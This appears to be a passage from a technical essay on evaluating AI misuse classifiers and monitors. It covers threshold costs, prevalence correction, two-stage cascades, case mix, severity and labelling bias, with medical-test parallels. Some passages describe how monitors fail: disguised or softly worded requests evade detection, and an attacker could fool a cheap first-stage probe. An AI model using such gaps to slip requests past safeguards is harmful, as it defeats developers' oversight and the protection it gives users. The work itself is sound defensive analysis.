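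Developers seldom state such a ratio, but one can infer it from their choices. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To set the threshold, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost no false alarms.

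The weights apply to error rates rather than to individual mistakes, so a larger weight on false alarms doesn't mean that each false alarm is worse than a miss. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, one percentage point of the false-positive rate covers 999 times as many requests as one point of the miss rate. The weights then imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, the same weights imply a ratio of about 10,000. How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm therefore depends on the prevalence as well as the weights.

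### Correcting scores from balanced training data

Applying the cost rule requires the probability that an item is harmful in live traffic. A classifier's raw output usually overstates this probability, because developers often train as well as test on enriched data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that use little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about building biological weapons and half harmless. A model that fits such data well learns probabilities that suit traffic in which half of all prompts seek this information, so they are far too high for live traffic, where far fewer do.

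The correction is a short formula. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set it out in 2002, and Elkan had proved an equivalent result the year before. If p_t is the harmful share of the training data and q_t is the model's output, the corrected probability is:

q = (p / p_t) × q_t / [(p / p_t) × q_t + ((1 − p) / (1 − p_t)) × (1 − q_t)]

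The formula weights the probability of each class by how much more or less common that class is in live traffic than in training, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. Like the rest of this theory, it assumes a pure prevalence shift. With balanced training data and a live prevalence of one in 1,000, an output of 0.99 becomes 0.09 and 0.999 becomes 0.50.

An operator who wants to flag requests that are more likely harmful than not should therefore set the threshold at 0.999 on the raw scale. Leaving it at 0.5, a common default, would produce about 321,000 false alarms in the 10-million-request example.

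The correction depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities and of the live prevalence. Elkan notes that some classifiers push their probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding the threshold for these by experiment. The live prevalence may also be unknown. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on balanced artificial data and tested it on data in which one class made up 10%. Correcting with the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When their method estimated the share from unlabelled data, accuracy was 93.6%, even though the average estimate was 14.7%. That error of nearly five percentage points did little harm there, but it would be 47 times a true share of 0.1%.

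### When a miss is costly enough to keep the threshold low

If misses are harmful enough, the same rule gives a threshold even lower than the original one. Suppose a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The best threshold in the example is then 1.23. The filter flags about 11% of benign traffic, or 1.1 million requests, and misses only about 67 of the 10,000 harmful ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are right, but under this assumption any stricter threshold would do more harm overall.

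Anthropic has followed this reasoning openly. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also gave its cybersecurity classifiers a safety margin, much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic describes the margin as adjustable, with a wider one blocking more benign requests but giving more confidence that the classifiers will catch harmful ones. The company accepted a very broad margin in biology at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. These margins are in the direction the formula recommends, but Anthropic does not quantify their effects, so outsiders cannot check whether they are the right size.

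The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss affect the best threshold only through their ratio, so making false alarms less harmful also justifies a lower threshold. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model harms the user less than refusing it. If rerouting made a false alarm a tenth as harmful, the best threshold would fall exactly as far as if a miss became ten times as harmful.

Retraining can reduce false alarms without adding misses, because it can move the scores of benign content away from those of harmful content. For the August 2026 update to its biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained it on new data. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. A large cut in false alarms therefore need not cause a large rise in misses, though the announcement gives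 no sensitivity figure to confirm this.

The cost rule gives every false alarm the same weight, which is doubtful when people review the flags. If reviewers start ignoring alarms, as Axelsson guessed they would, each additional false alarm makes it more likely that a correct flag goes unread. A threshold set low to catch more misuse can then cause more misses, unless something else sorts the flags before reviewers see them.

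### A second classifier for flagged items

The main way to deal with the many false alarms is to keep the low threshold and run a second, stronger classifier on whatever the first one flags. In the example, the first classifier flags 9,500 harmful requests and 199,800 benign ones. Suppose the second has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate on those requests. It then catches 8,550 harmful requests and raises 1,998 false alarms. Together, the two classifiers miss 1,450 harmful requests, 500 at the first stage and 950 at the second.

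| | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone, original threshold | 500 | 199,800 | 4.5% |
| First filter alone, threshold raised to 3.54 | 4,360 | 1,998 | 74% |
| First filter followed by second classifier | 1,450 | 1,998 | 81% |

For the same number of false alarms, the two classifiers together miss a third as many harmful requests as the first one alone with a higher threshold. The second classifier runs on only about 2% of traffic, so it can be a large and expensive model.

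Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explain the gain with likelihood ratios. If the two classifiers err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, here giving 47.5 × 90 = 4,275. They also work through a similar case for automated tools that attack an AI product and then judge whether the attack succeeded. When 5% of attacks actually succeed, a crude scorer has a precision of 14%, and adding an independent judge raises it to 57%.

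Independence is a strong assumption. Noumi and colleagues warn that two differently prompted copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second classifier always repeats the first one's verdict, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no information. Even if it repeats the first one's mistake on only one in ten of the benign items it receives and judges the rest as before, false alarms rise from 1,998 to about 21,800, and precision falls from 81% to 28%.

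The evidence is mixed on whether a 1% false-positive rate is realistic at the second stage. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary benign prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. A 14% false-positive rate at that stage would lower the example's precision to 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) reports a better result for its two-stage system on live traffic. In traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, a probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate among escalated exchanges was only about 0.9%. The two findings are compatible, because a probe that escalates one exchange in 18 will escalate many that are only mildly suspicious. Neither finding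 measures how much harm the systems missed in live use.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested the two-stage design more systematically. They wanted to reduce the cost of monitoring, since using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The second stage was always a full-sized model trained to detect requests about biological weapons. For the first stage, they tried several cheaper options, including smaller language models, a copy of the large model with only its last layer retrained, and probes. They compared the results by an area under the ROC curve that gives more weight to low false-positive rates, between 0.1% and 10%.

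The retrained layer and a probe that keeps a running average of its scores along the text worked best as first stages. Both cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing the system's performance. The saving depends on harm being rare, because the second stage then spends almost all its compute checking harmless prompts that the first stage did not clear.

The two-stage system often did slightly better than its compute-heavy second classifier alone, which is surprising because the first classifier is weaker. The team thinks this happens because the two models make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removes a larger share of the second's would-be false alarms than of its correct flags. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* supports the idea that the kind of classifier matters. On jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate language-model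 classifier than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at their monitors, which they consider an important gap. If an attacker can get the lightweight first stage to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger model.

Even without such an attacker, a second classifier that sees only flagged items cannot recover the 500 requests that the first filter missed. The operator can lower the first threshold, since an escalation takes only some computing time. If the example filter escalated 5.5% of benign traffic instead of 2%, it would miss about 180 harmful requests instead of 500, but the second classifier would have to clear nearly three times as many benign ones. Kramár's team instead sent only uncertain cases to the larger model and relied on the probe when its score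 was very high or very low. By sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, they got a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

An operator could also run two classifiers on all traffic and flag anything that either one flags. Each can catch requests the other misses, but their false alarms also add up, so both thresholds have to rise to keep the total the same. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors on the 344 softly worded requests. With total false alarms held at 1% of benign prompts, no pair beat the best single monitor. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne attributes this to both monitors treating blunt wording as a sign of harm, so a request that sounds mild enough to get past one is likely to get past the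 other.

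## Theory: when sensitivity itself does not carry over

A filter's sensitivity depends on what the harmful items are like, though not on how common they are, so it can fall between the test set and live traffic even if nobody moves the threshold. The monitors that Karne tested did badly on softly worded harmful requests. A filter tested mainly on blunt requests will therefore miss a larger share of the harmful ones in live traffic than it did in testing if users word them softly.

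*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the same problem in medicine to the definition of sensitivity, which refers to "individuals who have the disease" without specifying which population they belong to. Similarly, a sensitivity of 95% for a misuse classifier means little unless the population is stated, such as "the attacks our red team wrote" or "the harmful requests our users sent last month".

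### What has to stay the same

At a fixed threshold, sensitivity carries over if f1, the score distribution of harmful items, stays the same, as it does in a pure prevalence shift. Labelers must also use the same definition of "harmful".

In 2005 the journal *Machine Learning* published an exchange about when it is reasonable to expect sensitivity to stay the same as base rates change. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, advised against relying on this when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when an item's attributes cause it to belong to its class.

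They illustrated the causal case with a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the day is free. Suppose each condition holds independently on half of all days, and a program predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant. Its false-positive rate, the share of days without golf on which it predicts golf, is one third. If the golfer then retires and is free on 90% of days, golf becomes more common and the false-positive rate falls to 9%, although neither the program nor the golfer's rule has changed.

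Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the class often causes the features, rather than the reverse. An infection causes its symptoms, so a test's error rates stay the same when the infection becomes more common, as in Lipton's pneumonia outbreak. But they accepted the point about subclasses and gave mobile-phone fraud as an example. Fraudsters fall into groups that behave differently, as do legitimate customers, and these groups need not grow at the same rate.

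In misuse detection, the causal direction between text and label depends on how harm is defined. If harm means a malicious purpose, the purpose shapes the text. If a policy defines harm by content, the text determines the label. On either definition, harmful requests come from several groups, including bored teenagers, professional criminals and people testing the filter. A new jailbreak or a wave of bans can change the size of one group without affecting the others, and these shifts are probably a bigger worry than the causal direction.

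### Case mix

When harmful items come in several types, overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities on each type, weighted by each type's share of the harmful items:

overall sensitivity = w1 × sensitivity on type 1 + w2 × sensitivity on type 2 + …

Suppose a filter catches 98% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of disguised ones. In a test set where 90% of the harmful items are plain, its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 92%. If only 30% are plain in live traffic, its sensitivity there is about 57%. For 10,000 harmful live requests, a developer who trusts the test figure will expect about 780 misses, but the filter will miss 4,260, of which 4,200 are disguised. A larger test set with the same mix would make the 92% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 57%.

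Differences this large between types are common. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), large language models did reasonably well on most categories of harm, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught only about 45% of attacks on people's identity. On the OpenAI moderation set, GPT-5.2 caught 35% of graphic violence. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30.4% of sexually explicit images and 14.9% of self-harm images. Its precision was above 90% on both, so a reviewer who checked only the flagged images would have found few errors.

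A type can also be defined by how it is written rather than by its subject. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a statement, with no slurs or swear words, that public schools should not admit disabled children. Two of the language models tested flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms, did not. A test set that drew its hateful items from a list of slurs would contain no such statements.

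Developers could correct for case mix if they knew the mix in live traffic, but the mix among the requests the filter catches is different. In the example, the filter catches 2,940 plain requests and 2,800 disguised ones, so the two types look about equally common even though disguised requests are 70% of the total. Dividing each count by the filter's sensitivity on that type recovers the true numbers, 3,000 and 7,000. This works only for types that the developer has thought of and tested, and the flagged requests can't reveal a disguise that always gets past the filter.

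The same arithmetic applies to benign items. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-positive rate of 0.3% on ordinary prompts and 14% on harmless questions that resembled attacks. If these hard negatives made up half the benign items in a test set, the measured false-positive rate would be about 7%. If they made up 1% of benign requests in live traffic, it would be about 0.44%. The rate could return to 7% on a product for security professionals, so a company may need a separate figure for each product.

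Both mixes can change at once, and a rise in precision can then hide a fall in sensitivity. Suppose the example filter has these two false-positive rates. Its test set has mostly plain attacks and many hard negatives, so at a prevalence of one in 1,000 the developer would project a precision of about 1.3%. In live traffic, with mostly disguised attacks and few hard negatives, the precision is about 12%. The flags are nine times as reliable as expected, but the filter misses 43% of the harm instead of 8%.

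### Harm as a matter of degree

Harmfulness is usually a matter of degree, and a request is labeled "harmful" if it lies above some cut-off. A classifier is most likely to err near that cut-off. If live traffic is milder than the test set, harmful requests are rarer and a larger share of them lie near the cut-off, so sensitivity falls along with prevalence.

Brenner and Gefeller made this argument for medical tests in 1997. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain it with a similar simulation in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Each patient has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and counts as diseased if that value is 7 or more. The test measures the trait with some error. When the simulation shifts the whole population towards lower values, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each by as much as 30 percentage points over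 the range of prevalences.

A similar model works for misuse. Suppose the severity of requests follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and everything above a fixed cut-off is harmful. The filter's score is the true severity plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the filter flags scores above the same cut-off. Only the average severity of requests changes between the rows of this table.

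| Harmful share | Harmful items within 0.5 of the cut-off | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 85% | 15% |
| 10% | 63% | 77% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 76% | 71% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 68% | 0.2% |

The filter's errors are the same size in every row, but in the last row most harmful requests are so close to the cut-off that a small error takes them below it. The false-positive rate falls because most benign requests are now far below the cut-off. Precision in the last row is about 24%. A developer who projected it from the first row, using the formula for a pure prevalence shift, would have predicted 0.6%.

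How far sensitivity falls depends on the shape of the population's distribution as well as on prevalence. Usher-Smith's team also simulated a population whose distribution had two humps, one mostly healthy and one mostly ill, so that few people were near the cut-off. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 98% in this population and 85% in the single-hump one.

Testers can create two humps unintentionally. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that researchers evaluate on hospital patients with confirmed infections and on visitors to an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in that study, but 72% and 92% among ordinary patients with coughs and colds. If 10% of those ordinary patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result is right 50% of the time, not 78% as the study's figures would suggest. A misuse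 test set that combines red-team attacks with obviously harmless requests, such as cake recipes, has the same flaw.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how detection varies with severity. Its test set has 988 AI replies, and people graded the harmful ones from level 1 to level 4. For invasion of privacy, the levels run from discussing the subject to giving actionable instructions. Llama Guard 3, an open moderation model, caught 10.2% of replies at level 1, 46.4% at level 2, 77.3% at level 3 and 75.3% at level 4. None of the seven moderators compared caught more than about a fifth of level 1 replies, though the best caught 96.7% at level 4.

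Given these figures, Llama Guard 3's sensitivity would be 76% if harmful replies were split evenly between levels 3 and 4, but 38% if half were at level 1 and the rest were spread evenly over the other levels.

Whether that drop matters depends partly on where the developer puts the cut-off. Yin and colleagues left level 1 replies out of the training data for their own harmful-or-safe classifier because including them hurt its results on other test sets. The reason may be that other policies count such replies as safe. Misses at level 1 may therefore reflect a disagreement about policy as much as a failure to detect. They are also the least harmful misses. A drop in sensitivity caused by milder traffic is less alarming than an equal drop caused by attackers learning to disguise their requests.

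### Counting only the harm that comes to light

Developers can measure a filter's sensitivity wrongly even when it has not changed. To calculate it, they need to know how many harmful items the filter missed, but they often rely on the filter itself to find harmful items.

Suppose live traffic contains 10,000 harmful requests and the filter catches 5,000. Users report another 200, and nobody ever discovers the other 4,800. The company knows of 5,200 harmful requests, of which the filter caught 5,000, so its sensitivity appears to be 96% when it is really 50%. If r is the share of misses that come to light, and people check every flag, then:

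apparent sensitivity = sensitivity / [sensitivity + r × (1 − sensitivity)]

Here r is 4%. With the same r, a filter that caught only 20% of the harm would appear to catch 86%. As r approaches zero, the apparent sensitivity of any filter that catches some harm approaches 100%, so a filter looks better when the company finds a smaller share of its misses.

Facebook's figures for hate speech show how wide the gap can be. The company's "proactive rate" is the share of removed hate speech that it found before any user reported it. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put this rate at over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company began reporting it. Yet an internal study from the same year, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech.

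The two figures are compatible. If Facebook removed 50 of every 1,000 hateful posts and found 48 or 49 of those before users did, its proactive rate would be about 97% while 950 posts stayed up. According to Daily Maverick, a company spokesman replied that the low figure counted only automatic removals and left out posts that Facebook had demoted or taken down after human review. But the 97% does not measure sensitivity. Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, wrote that it does not show what the company is missing, and he recommended judging Facebook by prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech, which was about 0.05%.

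User reports are likely to help an AI company even less. People who see a hateful post can report it, but someone who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot has no reason to report the conversation, and usually nobody else has read it.

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients who tested positive on the test under study. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical scan of 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. It looks normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

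The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales the biopsy results in each group up to the full group. If 50 of 75 biopsies found cancer after an abnormal scan, then about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. If 5 of 40 biopsies found cancer after a normal scan, then about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans have it. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

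This correction requires checking at least some unflagged items, and it is unstable when those checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none, however bad the scan was. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the usual corrections are inadequate for screening programmes, where missed cases are rare by design. The problem is worse for misuse filters, because a reviewer may have to read thousands of unflagged requests to find one miss.

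The correction also assumes that, within each group, whether a patient gets the definitive test is a matter of chance. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that nobody can test this assumption from the available data, because it concerns information that nobody recorded. A company that scaled up user reports in this way would be treating the harm users notice as a random sample of the harm the filter misses. Using different checks for the two groups causes another bias. If people review the flags and a less capable model reviews everything else, the two may apply different definitions of harm. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each check.

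Searching for misses where they are likely finds them faster but doesn't show how common they are overall. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined posts on the social network Bluesky that resembled known harmful content but carried no moderation label. Of these, 289 had also escaped the network's automated rules, and two annotators judged 36 of the 289, about one in eight, unsafe. This shows that the system misses harmful posts, but the rate cannot be extended to all unlabelled posts, and the search would not have found harm unlike anything already known.

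### Errors in the reference labels

Suppose instead that a developer draws a random sample of live traffic and has every item labelled. The labeller, whether a person or a stronger model, will still make mistakes. When harm is rare, those mistakes can make a good filter appear to perform very badly, even if the labeller is very accurate.

To see how, take everything the labeller calls harmful and ask what share of it the filter flags. This set contains truly harmful items that the labeller recognised and benign items that the labeller got wrong. If the filter and the labeller err independently, the filter flags the harmful items at its true sensitivity and the benign ones at its false-positive rate. With p as the prevalence:

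apparent sensitivity = [p × a × sensitivity + (1 − p) × b × false-positive rate] / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here a is the labeller's sensitivity and b is the labeller's false-positive rate. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) uses the same method to simulate how several measures change with prevalence.

In this example, the filter has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and the labeller has 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. On a test set that is half harmful, the filter's apparent sensitivity is 89.5%, close to the true 90%. The table breaks down the items labelled harmful among 10 million requests when one in 1,000 is truly harmful.

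| Labelled harmful | Filter flags | Filter does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| **Actually benign** | 500 | 49,450 | 49,950 |
| **Total** | 9,050 | 50,400 | 59,450 |

The filter appears to catch 9,050 of the 59,450 requests labelled harmful, or 15%. Most of those requests are benign ones that the labeller got wrong, and the filter was right not to flag them. The labeller has the same base-rate problem as the filter, so only 16% of the requests it labels harmful are harmful. At a prevalence of one in 100, the filter's apparent sensitivity would be about 60%, and at one in 10,000 it would be under 3%. A developer who compared the test result with the live one would wrongly conclude that the filter had become much less sensitive.

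A specificity of 99.5% is also optimistic for a labeller. Foody cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images. In the live-traffic example, the apparent sensitivity would reach 80% only if the labeller mislabelled no more than about one in 8,300 benign requests.

The problem is fairly easy to detect, though, because rereading the apparent misses more carefully would show that only about one in 53 is real. This wouldn't recover the 50 harmful requests that both the filter and the labeller missed, but 50 out of 10,000 hardly affects the result.

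Errors that the filter and labeller share instead inflate the estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test never gives a false positive but finds only half of the true cases. If its errors are independent of those of the test under study, the measured sensitivity is correct, at 80%. If the two tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%. This happens because the reference test tends to miss the cases that are hard to detect, so most of the other test's misses are not counted.

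This could easily happen when one language model labels traffic for another. The filter described earlier catches 98% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones, so its true sensitivity is 57% in traffic where 70% of harmful requests are disguised. If the labeller has the same two sensitivities and never mislabels a benign request, the filter's apparent sensitivity is 70%, even if the two models err independently within each type, because both miss most disguised requests. If the labeller recognised only plain requests, the apparent sensitivity would be 98%.

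Developers can correct for independent errors if they know the labeller's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a model's sensitivity and specificity from a set of items that people have also labelled. They then apply a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

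In the example, the labeller calls 0.5945% of requests harmful, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the labeller's specificity were estimated at 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the result would be slightly below zero. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 benign items with reliable human labels, and even that would not be precise enough here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction may not hold equally well for every model in a comparison. For example, a labeller might share more blind spots with a filter from the same developer than with a rival's.

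### Telling the causes apart

Case mix and severity change how much harm the filter catches, while biased collection and label errors change only the estimate of it. A developer who sees a surprising sensitivity estimate needs different data to investigate each cause.

| Cause | What it distorts | Direction | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | True sensitivity and false-positive rate | Sensitivity falls if live harm is harder to detect and rises if it is easier; the false-positive rate rises with the share of hard negatives | Error rates for each type of item, and the share of each type in live traffic |
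| Harm as a matter of degree | True sensitivity and false-positive rate | Both fall if live traffic is milder | Severity grades for the test set and for a random sample of live traffic |
| Biased collection | Measured sensitivity | Too high when most known harm comes from the filter's own flags | Labels for randomly chosen unflagged items |
| Errors in the reference labels | Measured sensitivity | Too low when errors are independent and harm is rare; often too high when the filter and labeller miss the same items | A careful second reading of the apparent misses, and of a random sample that both passed as benign |

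## Evidence from medical tests and human searchers

Doctors often use a test on people quite unlike those in the studies that validated it, and medicine has decades of data on the results. The closest medical counterpart to an enriched test set is a study that compares known patients with a separate group of healthy people. Psychologists have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This matters for misuse classifiers because people supply many of the reference labels.

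### Tests tried on the plainly sick and the plainly healthy

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many diagnostic tests had turned out to be useless after a promising start. They identified two main problems, either of which can make sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are. The first was that investigators tried a test on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. The second was that the test result could influence the final diagnosis, or the diagnosis could influence how someone read the test.

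A blood test for bowel cancer shows how large the first problem can be. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, describe an early study of carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. Levels were high in 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower in healthy people and people with other conditions. Later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers, other cancers and other gut disorders. The test did so much worse on them that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis or screening.

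The first study's sensitivity was 97%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 99.5%. Even the lower end of that interval did not suggest a problem, because the interval accounts only for chance differences between these 36 patients and others with equally advanced cancer. Jaeschke and colleagues remark that almost any test can distinguish healthy people from the severely ill. They recommend trying a test on the people doctors would use it on, including those with conditions easily confused with the disease.

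### How much the design inflates accuracy

To compare many different tests, researchers usually combine sensitivity and the false-positive rate into one number, the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [false-positive rate / (1 − false-positive rate)]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1, while the example filter, with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, has a ratio of 931. The *relative diagnostic odds ratio* (RDOR) is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with some design flaw divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without it. An RDOR of 3 means the flawed studies report an odds ratio three times as high.

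Lijmer and colleagues published the first large set of these figures in 1999, from 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did the same with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, excluding the meta-analyses Lijmer's team had used. The table lists the RDORs, with 95% confidence intervals, for the flaws most relevant to misuse classifiers.

| Design flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
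|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of sick and healthy people | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) for severe cases and healthy controls; 1.1 (0.4–3.4) for other such designs |
| Different reference tests for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| No blinding, or only partial blinding, between test and reference | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |

With an RDOR of 3, the example filter's score of 931 would be inflated threefold, and its true score would be about 310. If the false-positive rate stayed at 2%, sensitivity would be 86% instead of 95%. If sensitivity stayed at 95%, the false-positive rate would be 5.8%, and precision at a prevalence of one in 1,000 would fall from 4.5% to 1.6%. Cutting sensitivity to 50% with the false-positive rate at 2% would take an RDOR of 19. The average medical study of this kind therefore overstates accuracy, but by far too little to explain a filter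 that catches 95% of misuse in testing and half in use.

Severe cases and healthy controls most resemble red-team attacks and innocuous requests, but the figure of 4.9 for that design comes from only five studies of two tests. The inflation was severe for a blood assay for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse, and the confidence interval includes no inflation. Averages across tests also hide some of a flaw's effects. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity can leave the RDOR near 1.

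Some ways of choosing patients make a test look less accurate. Rutjes and colleagues found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 0.5 for studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms. They suggest that patients who clearly have the condition, or probably don't, may not be referred, which leaves the harder cases. A test set of challenging or ambiguous conversations, like the one OpenAI describes, could understate a filter's accuracy for the same reason.

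Enrichment by itself seems to do no harm. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. From this one group they drew samples with one, two, three or four clot-free patients for every patient with a clot, 100 samples at each ratio. The accuracy estimates were very similar to those for the full group. The positive predictive value of one blood test was 0.30 in the full group and a median of 0.30 in the samples. (A sample with more sick patients can only reproduce that figure if the analyst weights it back to the original prevalence.)

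Unlike the early cancer study, this study drew the sick and the healthy from the same waiting room. A developer could get the same benefit by taking both harmful and benign test items from live traffic, if it could find the harmful ones without relying on the filter. Recruiting the sick and the healthy separately need not distort the result. When *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* excluded studies that had done so, sensitivity was 76.6% and specificity 98.5%, both similar to the figures for all studies.

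### Whether accuracy changes with prevalence

Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined whether a medical test performs differently depending on the prevalence of disease among the people studied. They analysed 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, excluding studies whose investigators had set the prevalence themselves. In eight of the 23 meta-analyses, prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity, specificity or both.

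In all eight, specificity was higher where prevalence was lower, so the tests did not simply get worse as disease got rarer. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the pooled effect on specificity as a fall of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rises. Sensitivity was significantly lower at low prevalence in only two of the eight, and the pooled data showed no significant association between sensitivity and prevalence.

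Individual tests varied far more. In Leeflang's data on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity was 98% and specificity 58% in the study where 82% of patients had a clot. In the study where 25% did, sensitivity was 69% and specificity 97%. If a doctor at the second hospital had relied on the first hospital's figures, Bayes' rule would have given a positive scan a 44% chance of being right, when the true figure was about 88%. The doctor would also have expected the scan to miss 2% of clots, when it was missing 31%. Both errors go the same way as in the earlier filter example, where flags are more reliable in live traffic than in testing but misses are more common.

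Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. This time sensitivity rose with prevalence. In studies where more than 75% of patients were sick, the odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.98 times as high as in studies where 25% or fewer were sick, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.28 times as high. Murad and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies were too small to detect the effect on sensitivity.

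For a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate at the high end, those odds ratios would imply about 91% sensitivity and a 0.6% false-positive rate at the low end. The filter would miss misuse nearly twice as often but raise false alarms less than a third as often. The typical effect on sensitivity is therefore modest, and the effect on false alarms is larger.

Neither team thinks that prevalence itself causes these differences, but it is correlated with factors that may. For example, specialist clinics see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Leeflang's team found that prevalence was associated with specificity more often than with sensitivity, and infers that studies differ mainly in the kind of people who do not have the disease. Developers should probably worry as much about whether their benign test items are realistic as about whether their harmful ones are.

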